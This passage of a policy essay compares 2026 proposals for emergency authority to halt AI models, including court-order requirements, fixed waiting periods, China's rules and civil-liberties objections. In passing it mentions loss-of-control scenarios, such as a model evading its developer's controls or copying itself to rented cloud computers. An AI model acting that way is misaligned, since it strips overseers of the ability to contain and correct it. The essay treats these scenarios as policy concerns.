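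Under the SAFE AI Act and California's recommendations, a developer would have to comply with an emergency order to stop before contesting it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes giving the Commerce Secretary "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This goes beyond the 2024 bill's requirement that companies build an off switch, because officials could order them to use it.

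Anthropic has proposed that the government should need a court's approval to block an AI model. Under its draft federal bill, which Politico obtained in October, the Commerce Department would have to prove to a court that the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. In a letter to Governor Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic proposed a similar process for California, in which the attorney general would ask a court to pause the model. Stanciuc's *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* (2026) reports that the court could stop a model's release,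 its use inside the company, or further work on it.

| Proposal | What triggers action | Who decides | When a court rules | How long a block lasts | Support and opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | An emergency involving a dangerous model | State officials | After the order | No limit in the governor's announcement | Safety advocates support them; the next governor promises legislation |
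| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A serious and immediate danger | The Commerce Secretary | After the order | No limit in the sponsors' statement | Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor it |
| MONITOR Act | A developer's plan to release an advanced model | A new regulator in Commerce | After a refusal | Until the regulator approves the model | Schiff sponsors it, with no Republican |
| FRONTIER Act | Evidence that a model is dangerous, mainly from licensed outside verifiers | A new regulator in Commerce | When the attorney general seeks fines | Fines in the July version run up to $1 million per violation per day | Trahan leads the revised version; Obernolte is no longer on it |
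| Anthropic's draft federal bill | An imminent risk above the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage | A judge, at Commerce's request | Before the block | As long as the court orders | Safety advocates criticize it |
| Anthropic's letter to Newsom | A near-term risk of catastrophic harm | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Before the block | As long as the court orders | OpenAI backs shutdown controls but not court orders |

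Requiring a court order before the government uses emergency powers need not be slow. Judge Pym signed the order against Apple on the day prosecutors asked for it, without hearing from the company. Judge Lin heard both sides in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon and ruled 17 days after Anthropic sued. So the protection a court order gives a developer depends on whether the judge hears from the developer, and a law could set a short deadline for that hearing.

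How long a judge can safely take also depends on whether the model is already in use. Holding back a new model while a judge considers the case does the public little harm, but even a week could be too long if the model is already helping attackers or has escaped its developer's control. A single rule for both situations will probably be too slow for one or too harsh for the other.

The summer's incidents began with agents the companies were running internally, so a rule that applies only at release would probably not have stopped them. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test a model before its developer uses it internally, and California wants independent testing from training onward. Both address internal use better than the licensing system in MONITOR.

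### The trouble with "imminent"

Anthropic, an incumbent that also considers itself a safety advocate, had its proposals ready before the crisis. On 10 June, two days before Commerce's letter about Fable, it published a framework calling for the government to have legal authority to block dangerous models. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted fines tied to a company's global revenue. Anthropic told Politico that the draft bill put this framework into legislative form.

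Other safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation later. The first argument is plausible. In June, Commerce took Fable off the market by sending a letter, without going through a judge. Under the draft, it would have needed evidence that people using Fable could soon cause a catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* also noted that Commerce would in effect be the only agency able to stop a model.

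If officials can act only when a catastrophe is "imminent", they will always have little time to argue their case, and the developer will have little time to answer. A test based only on dangerous abilities would let officials start earlier, but nearly every advanced model could fail it. To ease the time pressure, Anthropic's draft would require evaluators who find an imminent risk to report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment. This helps only if they finish while the danger is still some way off.

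Anthropic seems to have offered California more than it offered Congress. The proposal in its California letter would cover further work on a model and have developers pay into a state-run fund instead of paying auditors directly. The federal draft would let a company pay its own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. The leak therefore brought some of the scrutiny that a formal comment period would have, though only from people who follow such proposals closely.

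### Emergency powers first, standards later

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to come into force. They worry that this is too long, given how fast AI is improving.

The order of events matters as well as the length of the wait. For a year and a half, the secretary could halt models without the standards and evaluators that might show whether a halt was justified. The executive would gain first and safety advocates much later, if at all. Congress could reduce the imbalance by letting the emergency power expire unless Commerce had published the standards by a set date. This would avoid the weakness of the British sunset clause, because Commerce would have to finish the safeguards to keep the power.

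The sponsors are not rushing. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later, and Representative Don Beyer said they were still asking experts for comments on the text. He wanted Congress to act swiftly and also to "get it right", but those aims conflict when a bill is large.

### Building a wait into the rules

Some proposals would slow the technology down rather than give officials power to act faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

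A fixed wait has an advantage over an emergency order because nobody has to prove that anything is wrong. It starts whenever a company trains a much stronger model, and everyone knows in advance roughly how long it will last. In 60 days, outside testers could look for dangerous abilities, and officials could question the company about the results. By comparison, Commerce and Anthropic privately settled their dispute over one weakness in Fable's safeguards in 18 days.

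But waiting does nothing by itself. The FBI held the San Bernardino phone for 70 days before anyone asked the contractor who could open it. Unless the law names someone to examine the model during the wait and gives that person access, the rule will only delay a developer's next project by two or three months. The rule would also need to define "much stronger", and companies would have a strong interest in how regulators wrote that definition.

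Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own new models, for capabilities research. It also said it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. The estimate suggests that one company can do little to slow the field by waiting alone, but it doesn't measure the effect of Amodei's proposal, which would cover all the leading developers.

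David Sacks, now an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He has reason to be suspicious, since a market leader would be helping to write the rules for its rivals. The waiting period is a poor example of capture, though, because it would most restrict the companies with the strongest models. Compulsory assessments and embedded evaluators could well favor large developers if legislators applied them to small ones too.

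The SAFE AI Act would similarly let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. California's recommendations would let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which officials there call recursive self-improvement. Both would give regulators more time before the next hard decision, and also power over research that has not yet hurt anyone.

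### What could a government do in time?

Legislators can also lengthen the deliberation window by agreeing before a crisis on who will have which powers. AI developers have tried this approach with "if-then commitments", in which a company names a dangerous ability in advance and says what it will do if a model shows it.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked what governments would need to handle an AI crisis. Most of the team worked for Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce. In their example, an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Somebody would have to notice, and one agency would have to take charge, with legal power over the companies that own the computers.

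For the pilot study, the team collected scenarios of four kinds: loss of control over an AI system, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and a group using AI to concentrate power. To avoid choosing only obvious scenarios, they looked for a scenario matching each of the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They listed 65 things a government might have to do, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each pair in each scenario, a rater judged whether it applied, whether the government could carry it out in time, and whether it was indispensable, then scored its effectiveness and side effects.

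The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself. It rightly presents the numbers as illustrations of the method. In the great majority of cases, the team judged that a government could not use the capability in time without preparing it first. Capabilities involving private AI infrastructure tended to be the least available. Governments looked better prepared for cyberattacks and biological attacks, where existing agencies could improvise some responses, than for loss of control or concentration of power. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so lacking any one of them could defeat the whole response.

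If this is even roughly right, a power to halt models is worth much less alone than its sponsors suggest, because an order signed within the hour won't stop a model running on computers nobody has located. The pilot also suggests starting with mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries, which ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities. Such coordination seems useful nearly everywhere but rarely enough on its own. When the team counted only decisive actions, mobilizing institutions passed the test in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing deployed models.

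Preparation can also commit officials to the wrong plan. Mengesha and his co-authors note that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. Hermann's officials who had a plan ready ran the same risk. If a law defines an emergency narrowly, officials may look for an old statute to stretch, as Commerce did in June.

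### China's rules before a crisis

China has done more to settle authority in advance. In February 2025 its government added AI risks to the national emergency response plan, which also covers epidemics and cyberattacks. Its emergency law divides the work into prevention, warning, response and recovery, and officials have been extending that approach to AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) treats China's rules for generative AI as a foundation for such planning. Under those rules, providers whose public services could influence opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

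China's regulator therefore already has the legal power to act when something goes wrong. In June, American officials had no comparable authority over a model already on sale. But China's release rules don't apply to systems that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so they might not have covered the kind of incident that alarmed Washington.

The assessments also examine whether a model upholds "core socialist values", along with discrimination, privacy and reliability. Regulators can therefore use them to block a model that criticizes the government as well as a dangerous one, and Chinese courts are not independent enough to keep the two uses separate. Settling powers in advance saves time in any country, but it protects people from misuse of those powers only if somebody outside the executive can enforce the limits.

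### Civil-liberties objections

American critics see some of the same danger at home. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argues in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens constitutionally protected expression. A lecture published by LawAI, a legal research institute, makes the broader argument that AI crises will justify wide presidential action because judges have deferred to presidents in emergencies since the Civil War.

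Supporters of new laws can reply that officials already have the power Londono fears, as Lutnick's letter about Fable showed, and that a statute requiring evidence of a serious danger would be an improvement. That is true only if Congress also stops officials from using export letters for this purpose. Otherwise a Commerce Secretary who could not meet the new test could send another letter, and the new law would add to the executive's powers without limiting them. Safety advocates disliked that Anthropic's draft would make it harder to block a model than it is now, but civil libertarians have reason to want that change.

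Judges are a less certain protection, as the split between Lin and the D.C. Circuit showed. A judge who has to decide within hours, while a cabinet secretary predicts mass deaths, will probably sign the order. Independent evaluators would help by giving the judge evidence from someone other than the officials seeking the order.

Blocking an AI model because it can design a pathogen resembles ordinary product regulation, but blocking it because of its opinions would be censorship. Lutnick's phrase "alignment" with American interests is loose enough that it could cover both. Legislators could specify in the law that a model's political views are never grounds for an emergency order.

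Officials could also do less damage by restricting less access. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic agreed that every leading developer should be able to shut its models down quickly, but it warned that a law focused only on shutdown could give false comfort. It preferred narrower steps, such as turning off one AI agent or cutting off one customer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping its models running, but its argument is sound. In June the order against Fable cut off every customer over a weakness that only some would have exploited. A mistaken order against one account is easy to reverse, so officials could reasonably issue it within hours and hear objections the next day.
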